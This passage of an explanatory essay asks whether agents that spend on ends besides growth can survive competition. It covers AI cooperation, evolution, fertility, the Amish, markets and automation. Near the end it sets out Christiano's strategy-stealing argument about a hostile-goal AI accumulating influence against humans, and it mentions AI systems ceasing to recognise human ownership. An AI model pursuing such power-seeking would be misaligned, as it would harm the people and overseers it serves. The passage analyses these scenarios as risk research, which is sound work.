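Millidge doesn't expect cooperation, or the values that develop from it, to appear everywhere. In the talk, Millidge lists six conditions for cooperation and considers whether a world of many AI systems would meet them.

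| Condition | Why it matters | Prospects among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Groups can restrain any one member | Uncertain; gaps in ability could become very large |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by dealing than by fighting | Weaker if each agent wants only one thing |
| Cheating is possible but controllable | Many values exist to discourage it | Agents that can read each other's code may make cheating impossible |
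| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Memory could be excellent, if identities are stable |
| Good communication | Agents can make and adjust agreements | Probably much better than among humans |
| Limited computation | Agents rely on general rules, not case-by-case calculation | May fail for very capable agents |

Several features of AI favour cooperation. Programs could exchange internal states directly, remember a betrayal for decades and inspect one another for deceit. Millidge thinks they might cooperate far more than humans do, and might merge into larger minds, much as single cells once joined to form animals.

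Reputation deters cheating less reliably than the table suggests. In the calculation above, an agent that can discard its name and return as a stranger has little to lose by cheating, however good everyone's memory is. Copies raise a similar problem, because a victim must decide whether to blame one copy or all of them. An AI economy would need lasting identities before good memories could deter cheating.

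Equality of power matters most for humans. Millidge points out that an agent can be stronger than any other single agent and still weaker than all the others combined, which leaves room for coalitions. Coalitions help agents that have something to offer, and biological humans would have little to offer if they become as uncompetitive at work as Carlsmith expects. Carlsmith doubts that the incentive to cooperate extends to kindness towards the weak. Millidge proposes making as many AI systems as possible care about humans from the start, even if their values only partly overlap, so that humans have many allies that can act together.

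The condition about computation raises a different problem. People follow rules such as "do not steal" partly because working out the consequences of every possible theft would take too long, and over time they come to value the rule itself. An agent able to calculate the best moment to betray each partner would need no such rule. Even if it concluded that betrayal was never worthwhile and behaved impeccably, Millidge doubts that a moral philosopher would recognise it as having values. But these calculations may continue to require a lot of computation, because the agent's partners would be complex minds too and would become harder to predict as everyone became more capable.

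### Does relaxed competition do better?

Alexander's 2020 essay "Studies on Slack" argues that slack, rather than competition, can allow costly traits to evolve. Slack is freedom from immediate pressure, as when an animal has more food than it needs or a firm has no close competitor. Alexander imagines a planet where an eye needs three parts, which must evolve one at a time and are useless until all three are present. Each part increases the animal's food needs by 1 percent. Under perfect competition, any animal with only the first part loses to its rivals, so the eye never evolves. Where competition is weaker, some animals with one or two parts survive long enough for the third to appear.

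Kimura's formula for chance takeovers shows how much population size matters. Suppose an improvement needs more than one part, and the first part alone reduces an animal's offspring by 1 percent. In a population of 50, the descendants of a single animal with that part have about a 1.2 percent chance of taking over, compared with 2 percent if the part had no effect on offspring. In a population of 1,000, the chance is about one in 24 billion. Small or sheltered groups can therefore reach improvements that a large, fiercely competitive population would miss. Alexander sees nested competition as a useful compromise. For example, firms compete with each other but can give their own researchers time to work on ideas that may take years to produce results.

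Millidge thinks slack mainly produces drift. Most random changes to a working design make it worse, and an agent that drifts away from what competition rewards is unlikely to drift towards anything people would value. Lenski's bacteria give this some support, since strains with high mutation rates lost many abilities that selection was not maintaining. But unlike a gene that selection no longer maintains, a person with free time can work to preserve what they value. Someone who loves chess will notice that their game is getting worse and practise.

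The two views can be combined. In Alexander's example, the eye evolves during slack, then spreads through competition once it works. Millidge describes a source of cooperative drives that already help agents compete, while slack gives agents room to pursue ends that don't. Neither reliably produces good outcomes. Selection has favoured parental love, but also infanticide, which Berghänel names as a high risk for young macaques before weaning. Agents with slack can use their free time for cruelty as easily as for art. Carlsmith worries more generally that, although power and goodness may often go together, hard selection for power alone tends to separate them, because it will favour any way of gaining power that leaves goodness out.

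### Traits that pay and ends pursued for themselves

A young macaque presumably plays because it wants to, rather than to become a better fighter, and it wants to because play helped its ancestors. Selection can thus produce agents that pursue an end for its own sake, as long as doing so helps them reproduce. An agent that loves playing will carry on even after it has learned enough that more play brings little benefit, whereas an agent that plays only to gain skill will stop at that point.

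Suppose that an agent spends a fraction *x* of its resources on play, and that the skills it gains add to its growth, but with diminishing returns:

growth rate = r(1 − x + 0.4√x)

Growth is fastest when *x* is 4 percent, at 1.04 times *r*, so a pure replicator would spend 4 percent of its resources on play. An agent that never played would grow 3.8 percent more slowly, and its holdings would halve relative to the pure replicator's about every 26 times the replicator doubled. An agent that loved play and spent 10 percent on it would grow only 1.3 percent more slowly, and its relative holdings would halve about every 77 doublings. If play brought no return, they would halve every 10.

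So an agent can be quite devoted to a useful activity and still grow almost as fast as possible, as long as it spends only slightly too much on it. A competitor that spends exactly the optimal 4 percent will still dominate eventually. The agent's love of play also becomes a disadvantage if its surroundings change and skill no longer matters, as a large brain would be for a guppy in a stream without predators.

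Sometimes, however, caring about an end for its own sake helps an agent compete. A customer may trust a trader who hates lying more than one who is honest only while honesty pays, because the second will cheat when the stakes are high enough. If others can see agents' motives, the trader who hates lying gets deals that the calculating one can't. Inspecting AI systems could strengthen this effect if inspectors can tell a lasting commitment from a good imitation. The effect would protect only those ends that partners want an agent to have, which are much more likely to include honesty than a private love of music.

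### What a world of pure replicators might contain

If mixed agents do lose, the outcome depends on what pure replicators need to win. Bostrom feared that they might not need consciousness. Carlsmith thinks this may underestimate them, because they would have to build spacecraft, solve new problems and keep learning to spread between stars and fight off rivals. A questioner suggested that one superintelligence might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith agreed this was possible, but thought a blight with intelligent competitors would eventually have to be clever too.

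Consciousness has a fair chance of surviving if it comes with intelligence. Any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough may be conscious to some degree, but there is no accepted theory of consciousness to settle the question. Carlsmith is more doubtful about joy. Pure replicators would have wants, and pleasure might be tied to satisfying them, but this link is weaker than the one between consciousness and intelligence. Some people hope beauty will survive because they think whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is. Carlsmith objects that missiles work well and are not especially beautiful. Love might survive as cooperation between useful partners, but that would leave out much of what people mean by love.

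A world of pure replicators might be more varied than a universe filled with paperclips, because strategies could keep changing and provoking new ones, as they do in an ecosystem. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went much further and saw evolution as a movement towards God, in which complexity, consciousness and love rise together. Carlsmith does not share that faith. Wild nature may be a closer comparison. Some people find it magnificent and others find it appalling, and a world of pure replicators would also have wars fought with the best available technology. Carlsmith thinks such a world could be acceptable, but that the chance of it being very bad seems large enough to justify some limits on competition, even though whoever enforced them would hold dangerous power.

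## Are people who have fewer children being replaced by those who have more?

Most people in rich countries could raise more children than they do, but they spend the time and money on careers, travel, hobbies or a better start for the one or two children they have. This makes them the clearest living example of mixed agents. Bostrom points out that people who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs, but few people do either. Welfare programmes would keep children alive even if their parents couldn't support them, but couples rarely have very large families for that reason.

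Bostrom describes humans as in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning their evolved desires no longer fit the conditions that decide who leaves descendants. Our ancestors didn't need to want descendants in the abstract. A desire for sex and a fondness for babies were enough to produce them until contraception separated sex from reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this type of explanation as "adaptive lag".

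Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture might change sooner, as large families pass on beliefs that favour having many children. He cites the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control, whose women have nine children on average. He also cites a twin study in which Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive success than women of other religions, and university-educated women had 35 percent lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling.

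If children always got the same level of schooling as their parents, that last gap would halve the ratio of graduates to the least educated in under two generations. Instead, graduates have become far more common, because universities admit students whose parents never went to one.

### What small families gained and lost in Sweden

Having few children might still leave a family with more descendants in the long run than having many, if each child gets more money and schooling. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested this idea on 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala between 1915 and 1929. Old records gave the size of the families they grew up in, and Swedish registers listed their descendants up to 2009.

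People from families of one or two children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, and they were much more likely to go to university. These comparisons adjust for the parents' social position. The advantage of a small family was largest among the well-off, perhaps because the state pays for basic schooling however many siblings a child has, while siblings have to share the extras their parents pay for.

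The advantages lasted for at least three generations but faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0 percent of the variation in education among the children who grew up in it, 1.1 percent among their children and 0.3 percent among their grandchildren.

None of this produced more descendants. In the Uppsala study, the number of grandchildren and great-grandchildren rose almost linearly with the number of children, even in the largest families, so someone with half as many children had roughly half as many grandchildren. People in the study averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than would have given them the most descendants and below the about 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

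Goodman and colleagues conclude that small families help descendants succeed socially but not reproductively. They favour the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's suggestion that people evolved to pursue wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children. People still pursue them, although they no longer have that effect. Small families could still have lasting influence through wealth if it compounds across generations.

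The same data give reason to doubt that large families will replace small ones. People who grew up with six or more siblings had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people who grew up with one sibling or none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Higher death rates in large families hid part of the effect, and the difference in grandchildren was larger, at 0.11. But a preference for large families can spread by selection only if children acquire it from their parents, and most children in Uppsala did not.

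### Models of inherited fertility

Studies of twins and families elsewhere have found stronger inheritance. Heritability is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. For family size, it was close to zero before the demographic transition (the historical fall in death rates and then birth rates), and estimates for modern populations are usually between 0.2 and 0.4. A genetic leaning towards a large or small family probably matters more once people can choose how many children to have.

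The United Nations assumes in its population forecasts that fertility in countries with low birth rates will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, replaced that assumption with a standard equation for traits under selection:

change in fertility per generation = heritability × (average family size counted by child − average counted by mother)

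Average family size is larger when counted per child than per mother, because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average per mother is 2, but the average per child is 2.5. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the gap exactly one child whatever the average. Under that assumption and their heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation in every country that has completed the demographic transition.

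| Projection for 2100 | UN method | With inherited fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman, world | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Children per woman, Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| World population | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Population of Europe | 660 million | 800 million |

The model's weakness is that nothing in its equation ever stops the steady rise in fertility. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) object in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that, if the model were right, fertility should have been rising for decades in developed countries, and it has not. Collins and Page accept that cultural or environmental change could speed up or slow down the rise. Their projection is best read as an estimate of what selection would do if nothing else affected family size.

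*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models people who inherit preferences from their parents but copy their way of life from role models, who may be strangers. In a population where everyone has many children, someone who prefers a small family has nobody to copy. Once a few people start living that way, others who share the preference follow, and birth rates drop quickly. But those who still want many children after seeing the alternative have more descendants, and over the generations they bring fertility back up. Low fertility can last in this model only if people keep inventing new ways of life that attract the children of large families.

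It is unclear whether family size is becoming more or less inherited. Kolk and colleagues describe the link between parents' and children's fertility as substantial and growing. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France the link was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among women born in the late 1920s. Most earlier studies of developed countries found the link stable or growing, but they often covered fewer generations of women, some of whom had not finished having children.

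### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, have continued to have large families while their neighbours' families have shrunk. They are not pure replicators, since they devote a great deal to worship and community life, but their other ends happen to include raising many children.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 421,200 Amish adults and children in June 2026, up from 318,390 in 2017. The population grew by an average of 3.2 percent a year, which doubles it every 22 years, close to the college's own figure of about 20. Growth over the latest year was slower, at 2.5 percent, which would double the population every 28 years, but a single year's estimate is rough. At the nine-year average rate, the Amish would match today's US population of about 340 million in about 215 years.

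Few outsiders join, so this growth depends on how many children stay. Couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church as young adults. Five children per couple is 2.5 per adult, and if 85 percent stay, each generation is 2.125 times as large as the one before. With 25 years between generations, the population doubles every 23 years, which is about the actual rate. The table shows what happens if more children leave or couples have only three.

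| Children who leave | Doubling time, five per couple | Population in 2100, five per couple | Population in 2100, three per couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 23 years | 3.9 million | 860,000 |
| 30% | 31 years | 2.2 million | 490,000 |
| 45% | 54 years | 1.1 million | 240,000 |
| 60% | No growth | 420,000 | 90,000 |

According to Arenberg and colleagues, a high-fertility group that gains no converts shrinks if the number of children per adult, multiplied by the fraction of those children who keep their parents' ways, is below one. With five children per couple, the Amish could lose up to 60 percent of each generation without shrinking, but with three they could lose only a third.

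Amish families could well become smaller, because fertility has been falling among high-fertility groups almost everywhere. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born between the 1950s and the 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries and found that in 46 of them, later-born women had fewer children by age 30. In India, this number fell in each of 16 groups defined by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. Religious women in the United States still have more children than non-religious women, but family size fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The Amish have so far resisted this trend better than most groups.

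People who leave a high-fertility group can also sustain the population around it. Suppose that a society consists of a group like the Amish and a majority who have 1.6 children per couple, and that those who leave the group adopt the majority's habits. Write *F* for the number of children per adult in the group, *f* for the number outside it, and *l* for the fraction of the group's children who leave. If the group grows faster than the outsiders could alone, the ratio between them settles at

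outsiders ÷ members = lF ÷ [(1 − l)F − f]

If 15 percent leave the faster-reproducing group, the outsiders end up with 22 percent of the population and keep that share indefinitely, although they never have enough children to replace themselves. If 30 percent leave, the outsiders keep 44 percent. Mixed agents who can win over some of their rivals' offspring can therefore survive alongside a group that reproduces much faster.

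### Children or converts

The main reply to the fear that people with few children will disappear is that ideas pass between unrelated people, so those who hold them can gain followers without having children. A childless teacher may influence hundreds of other people's children. Values can spread this way within a few years, whereas differences in family size take generations to have much effect.

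In *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values*, Vogl and Freese (2020) analyzed surveys of about 12,000 US adults between 2004 and 2018. People who opposed same-sex marriage and abortion tended to come from larger families and to have more children. To measure the effect on public opinion, they recalculated it so that each family of origin counted once, however many children it had. They found that differences in family size in the previous generation had raised opposition to same-sex marriage by an average of 3.0 percentage points over the period.

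Opposition fell from 58 to 25 percent in fourteen years, and it fell about as much among people with many siblings as among those with few. Family size still affected how many opponents remained. There were 54.8 million in 2018, and there would have been 46.9 million if opposition had been unrelated to family size.

Family size can shift public opinion when neither side is winning many people over. Opinion on abortion barely moved in those years, and family size added 3.6 points to the opposition. That effect is small beside a rapid change in opinion, but it could decide a close vote.

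Worldwide, the two forces have been more evenly matched. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) used surveys from 78 countries to score support for women's equality in work, education and politics from 0 to 100. Between 1995 and 2022, the average score rose from 52.1 to 62.5 when all countries counted equally, but only from 52.7 to 55.2 when they were weighted by adult population.

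One reason is that the populations of less egalitarian countries grew faster. If each country's share of the world's adults had stayed at its 1995 level, the average adult's score would have reached 57.0, so uneven population growth cancelled about two fifths of the gain. Akaliyski and colleagues did not observe parents passing on their views, and death rates and migration also affect how fast a country's population grows. Within countries, women with less egalitarian views had only about 0.17 more children than other women, though they started having children about a year and a half earlier. Support for equality also fell in some regions, including South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, so people who change their minds do not always move towards the values of people with small families.

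Where people mix freely and opinion is moving, persuasion has worked much faster than differences in birth rates. But it works less well on groups that keep to themselves. Elizabethtown College lists rural isolation among the reasons Amish families start new settlements, 43 in the past year. Among high-fertility groups, those whose children leave least often grow fastest, so selection favours resistance to persuasion as well as large families. If the share of children who leave fell from 15 to 5 percent in the two-group example, the outsiders' lasting share would drop from 22 to 7 percent.

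## Do markets weed out firms and investors that spend on other things?

Unlike a family with fewer children than its neighbours, a firm that lets its rivals outgrow it may lose its customers and then its business. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 argued that competition therefore removes firms that do not maximise profit. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis and have often used it to justify assuming that firms maximise profit. Friedman held that a firm run in any other way tends to shrink, and that only outside money can keep it going. Alchian was more cautious, since a firm can survive by being better than its actual rivals without being the best possible.

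A firm that maximises profit is not necessarily a pure replicator, because its owners may spend their dividends on yachts or museums. Spending by the owners slows the growth of their wealth just as spending by the firm does, so both must be counted.

### Firms that live on their own earnings

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) tested the hypothesis in a model where each firm has one owner and can grow only by reinvesting its revenue. A firm's survival depends on its return on investment and its owner's discount factor, the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. If two owners are equally patient and one firm consistently earns a higher return, the other firm's share of capital falls towards zero.

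Suppose two owners each have 100 units of capital in their firms. The first firm earns 10 percent, and its owner reinvests 95 percent of the resulting 110 units (104.5) and lives on the other 5.5. The second firm could earn as much but spends 2 units on an orchestra, so it ends the year with 108. If its owner also reinvests 95 percent, the second firm's capital halves relative to the first's about every 38 years. But if the second owner lives on 3.5 units instead, both firms reinvest 104.5 and the one with the orchestra keeps pace indefinitely. A frugal owner can thus pay for a firm's other ends, although an equally frugal rival without an orchestra would outgrow both firms.

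Outside investors could make selection stricter by refusing to fund wasteful firms. In Blume and Easley's model, they do refuse if they all forecast profits correctly. If they disagree about which firms are profitable, however, some may keep funding firms that don't maximise profit. Blume and Easley give examples in which these mistaken investors grow wealthier, so they can continue funding such firms.

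### The most patient household

The economist Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that differences in patience would eventually divide society in two, with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) traces how later economists developed this idea. In 1980 Robert Becker proved a version of it for an economy in which households can't borrow. In the only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

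Suppose one household saves as long as capital returns more than 3 percent a year, and a less patient one saves only if it returns more than 5 percent. At a return of 6 percent, both save. As they add machines, each additional machine earns less, because there are only so many workers to use them. Once the return falls below 5 percent, the less patient household starts to spend its savings, while the patient one keeps buying machines. This continues until the return reaches 3 percent and the patient household owns everything.

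Even without capital, the impatient household can still consume a good deal. It gets 42 percent of all consumption if the two households do equal amounts of work, capital receives a third of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. It lives on its wages, which it can't spend in advance because borrowing is banned. In 1982 Truman Bewley studied an economy in which people can borrow against future income, and found that the consumption of every household but the most patient falls to zero within a finite time, because the others have already spent what they will earn.

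The patient household that wins is also a mixed agent, because once the return has fallen to 3 percent, it stops adding to its capital and spends its entire net income on whatever it likes. Becker's result favours a willingness to spend later, as in the life-history models of postponement. A pure replicator would still do better, since it would keep saving at returns below 3 percent, and the patient household would then run down its capital.

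Becker's proof covers only an economy that is already in a steady state. In versions of the model with discrete time, economists have found equilibria that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger show that these complications disappear when time is continuous, as Ramsey assumed. The most patient household then owns all the capital after a finite time, whatever the starting point.

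All of this assumes that a person's patience is fixed. Kochov and Song (2022), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, review a long dispute about whether people become more or less patient as they consume more. If they become less patient, the leading household saves less as it gets richer and several households can keep owning capital, while if they become more patient, early leads tend to widen. Kochov and Song see no way to settle the dispute by reasoning alone.

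### Investors who misjudge the odds

An investor can also lose ground by holding inaccurate beliefs. In a 1992 paper, Blume and Easley assumed that all investors save the same fraction of their wealth. The winners were those who maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth, which maximises its long-run growth rate. An investor with accurate beliefs but a different attitude to risk could still lose to one whose mistakes happened to produce a better portfolio.

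Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let investors choose how much to save and found that the most accurate win if all are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy in which nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Which investors win there depends only on their patience and accuracy, not on their attitudes to risk, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

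In *The Market Organism*, a conference paper from the same year, Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here *p* is the true probability of each outcome and *q* is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero when the investor's beliefs are exactly right and grows as they get worse. Any investor whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes.

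Two investors bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Each round, both consume the same fixed fraction of their wealth and stake the rest on heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. One knows that the coin is fair, and the other thinks it lands heads 60 percent of the time. The mistaken investor's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 1.2 after each head and by 0.8 after each tail. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so it halves about every 34 rounds.

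Patience can outweigh this error. If the mistaken investor reinvests 98 percent of wealth each round and the accurate one reinvests 95 percent, the mistaken investor's wealth relative to the accurate one's doubles about every 65 rounds. The mistaken investor eventually holds nearly all the wealth, and prices come to reflect a false belief about the coin. Similarly, an accurate investor who gives away 2 percent of wealth each round keeps pace with an otherwise identical investor who makes this error and gives nothing.

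In these models, a poor forecaster does not survive just because it can move prices. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* studies a trader large enough to move prices. The trader uses this power to buy more of the assets that pay off in the events it expects, and sells those that pay off in the events that actually happen. If the other traders are accurate and equally patient, the large trader still vanishes from the market.

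These results also require complete markets, in which people can bet on or insure against every possible event. If nobody can bet against an investor's false belief, the belief may do no harm. Suppose that income next year will be either 1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and that an extra dollar is worth twice as much in the bad year. The only investment available pays the same in either case. An investor with a discount factor of 0.9 who thinks the chance of a bad year is about 58 percent will value this investment as highly as an investor with a discount factor of 0.95 and accurate beliefs. The first investor is less patient, but overestimating the chance of a bad year makes up for it. If the two have the same income, they have no reason to trade, and both survive.

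Coury and Sciubba (2009) prove in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that impatient traders with false beliefs can survive in this way and affect prices while they do. If such a trader learned the truth, they would lose the fear that had kept up their saving and might no longer survive. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can insure against most of what might happen to a career or a business, so they probably favor accurate, patient investors less strongly than the complete-market results suggest. Blume and Easley add that their own conclusions may also fail in an economy that grows too quickly.

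### How maximising profit can bankrupt a firm

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite of Friedman's conclusion. They define profit as the payments investors receive over time, with later payments counting for less. In their model, a firm's earnings vary at random, and it goes bankrupt if it runs out of capital. Reserves protect the firm, but investors have to wait for any money it holds back.

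A profit-maximising firm pays its owners nothing until its capital reaches a certain level, then pays out everything above that level. Because its reserves can never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses is certain to use them up eventually, and the firm will fail. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can keep adding to its reserves, and it has some chance of lasting forever.

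Dutta and Radner's equations show how large the difference can be. Suppose a firm earns an average of $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and investors discount future payments at 5 percent a year. The best threshold is then about $8.4 million. The table compares this policy with two others for a firm that starts with that amount.

| Payout policy | Value to investors | Chance of surviving forever |
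|---|---|---|
| Everything above $8.4 million | $20.0 million | None; fails after about 120 years on average |
| $0.9 million a year | $14.2 million | 34% |
| $0.5 million a year | $9.4 million | 88% |

Safer firms can still attract investors, even though they are worth less to them, because investors need only the going rate of return. In this example, even a firm that follows the safest policy is worth more than the $8.4 million it starts with. A firm with an unusually good business can offer the going rate and still have some freedom in what it does with the rest. Only firms that are barely worth funding have to maximise profit. Even if new firms keep arriving, the profit-maximising ones keep failing while some of the others last, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit.

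Mixed firms benefit from this only if they build up reserves before spending freely on other ends. The surviving firms last because they retain more, and a firm can fail to maximise profit without doing so. A firm that kept to the $8.4 million threshold but gave half of each payout to charity would fail on the same schedule as before. The number of surviving firms can also be a poor guide to their share of wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate in number, while the few remaining profit maximisers hold most of the wealth.

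The market selection argument does hold in one version of Dutta and Radner's model, where anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. No investor would then accept less than the best return. Any delay in copying restores some freedom to spend on other things. Software comes much closer to instant, unlimited copying than factories, which take years to copy.

Takeovers are a further danger, because a buyer could acquire a firm with large reserves and pay out those reserves. Dutta and Radner leave takeovers out of their model but expect that high takeover costs would preserve much of a manager's freedom.

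### What happens to real firms

Markets leave a lot of inefficiency in place. Chad Syverson found that in a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. More productive plants do tend to grow faster and close less often, but if markets removed inefficient producers quickly, producers in the same industry should be about equally efficient.

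In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated efficiency from profitability, using data on US plants that made any of eleven fairly uniform products, such as concrete, sugar and block ice. The data included physical quantities as well as revenue, so they could tell whether a plant did well by producing more or by charging more. Differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in efficiency, so a plant with loyal customers can outlive a more efficient one that lacks them.

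Companies owned by charitable foundations are a closer test for mixed agents. In Denmark, foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These foundations can't sell their stakes for personal gain, and many give much of their income to science or culture. In 2004 Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies. In 2018 Thomsen and colleagues reported that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than others.

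Under Dutta and Radner's model, we would expect low debt and long survival in firms whose owners care about the firm's future. But founders usually hand a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so part of its later success may come from having been a good company already. The foundation's gifts also don't necessarily slow the company's growth. A family that owned the same shares would probably spend some of the dividends too, and spending them on houses instead of research grants would not make the company grow faster.

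Organisations with different aims have shared the American hospital industry for many decades. Nonprofits run more than half of the country's general hospitals, for-profit companies about a quarter, and state and local governments the rest. For-profit hospitals have not replaced the others, but this is weak evidence that spending on other ends does no harm, because nonprofit hospitals receive help that their rivals do not.

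### Who pays for the difference

The largest part of that help is tax exemption. Suppose a nonprofit and a for-profit hospital each earn a surplus of 10 percent on their capital. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the for-profit hospital has 7.9 percent left to reinvest. The nonprofit can spend 21 percent of its surplus on free care and still grow as fast as a rival that pays no dividends. If the rival does pay dividends, the nonprofit can spend more. But a nonprofit cannot raise money by selling shares, which makes it harder to expand quickly when demand rises.

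Staff and customers sometimes help pay for an organisation's other ends by accepting lower wages or higher prices. If wages take up 60 percent of a firm's revenue and its staff accept 5 percent less because they believe in its work, the firm saves 3 percent of its revenue. For a firm with a 10 percent profit margin, that equals 30 percent of its profit. The advantage lasts only if a rival without those ends can't attract the same people at the same wage.

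Market power works differently, because it helps any firm that has it. A firm that earns 15 percent on its capital in an industry where others earn 10 could spend a third of its profit on other ends and still match the growth of rivals that reinvest everything. But a new owner could stop the spending and keep the profit, so the firm is an attractive takeover target. Danish foundations prevent this by holding a majority of the votes.

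Donors replace money that an organisation spends on other ends, but this reduces their own wealth. If a donor gives away 2 percent of their fortune each year, it halves about every 34 years relative to that of an otherwise identical investor who gives nothing. A charity can outlast its original donors by finding new ones, and many donors give from their wages, which selection among owners of capital does not reduce.

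### If machines replace workers

In Becker's economy, households that lose their capital can still live on wages. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcast host Dwarkesh Patel ask what would happen if AI could do all the work. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument, in his 2013 book, that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

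Trammell and Patel think that Piketty was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour have complemented each other. As people accumulate hammers, each hammer becomes less valuable and the workers who use them become more valuable, so saving by the rich lowers their returns and raises wages. If robots could replace the workers, capital could grow without running short of labour. The owners could keep accumulating at a high return, and those who saved most would pull further ahead.

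Suppose that the two households from the Ramsey example now live in an economy where capital earns 10 percent a year however much of it there is, and nobody earns wages. The patient household spends 3 percent of its wealth a year and the impatient one 5 percent. If they start equal, the impatient household holds 12 percent of their combined wealth after a century. This is only a relative loss, since its own wealth has grown nearly 150-fold. A household that started with no capital would have nothing unless somebody gave it something, whereas in the economy with wages it could live on its labour.

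By this logic, the heirs of the most patient investors come to control the economy over time. The result depends much more on how fast they spend than on what they buy, so an heir who spends on art does no worse than one who spends on racehorses at the same rate. Unequal access to investments could widen the gap, because the best opportunities are increasingly in private companies that ordinary savers can't invest in. In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell also discusses whether autocratic countries could outgrow democracies under full automation, and how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can produce more machines without human labour.

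The essay's proposed remedies include taxes on capital and inheritance, coordinated across countries so that wealth can't move abroad. The economist Brian Albrecht objects to the taxes. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026), he calls an economy with no role for labour a knife-edge case. Before the economy reached that point, people would still do some of the work, and a tax on capital would hurt them by reducing the investment that makes them productive. Albrecht also points out that AI equipment loses value quickly as better models appear. If a machine earns 40 percent of its price in a year but loses 30 percent of its value, the owner's real return is only 10 percent, so high earnings from AI do not guarantee that fortunes will compound quickly.

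In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson is more hopeful about people who make things for others to read and watch, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. If customers keep paying extra for work because a human did it, households without capital will still have something to sell. The more this happens, the weaker Trammell and Patel's argument is.

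The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Piketty was wrong about the past but questions whether the essay describes a likely future. In *Dos Capital*, he lists the essay's assumptions, including that AI makes the world more stable, that people can keep passing wealth to their descendants, and that the universe continues to support humanity at all. These assumptions matter as much as the saving rates because a patient family's lead takes generations to build, and the family would lose it if a government confiscated the wealth or if AI systems stopped recognising human ownership.

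## Can an agent postpone its other ends and still keep up?

An agent that grows first and pursues its other ends later risks losing its gains before it can use them, as a patient family might lose its fortune to confiscation. In the life-history models, postponement left an agent only a factor of e behind a pure replicator, however long the wait. But in those models, both grew equally fast until the switch and kept what they had gained. A real mixed agent can count on this only if it can grow by the same methods as its rivals and they can't seize its holdings once it stops growing.

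### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) examined whether agents with different values can use the same methods. Suppose an AI with goals hostile to human ones controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should expect as large a share of the future as the AI, so humans together should expect 99 percent. Christiano took this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor.

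The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains about as much. The influence must also be flexible, like money or land, so that people can decide later what to do with it. They would postpone their own ends, competing as hard as the AI now and pursuing those ends afterwards.

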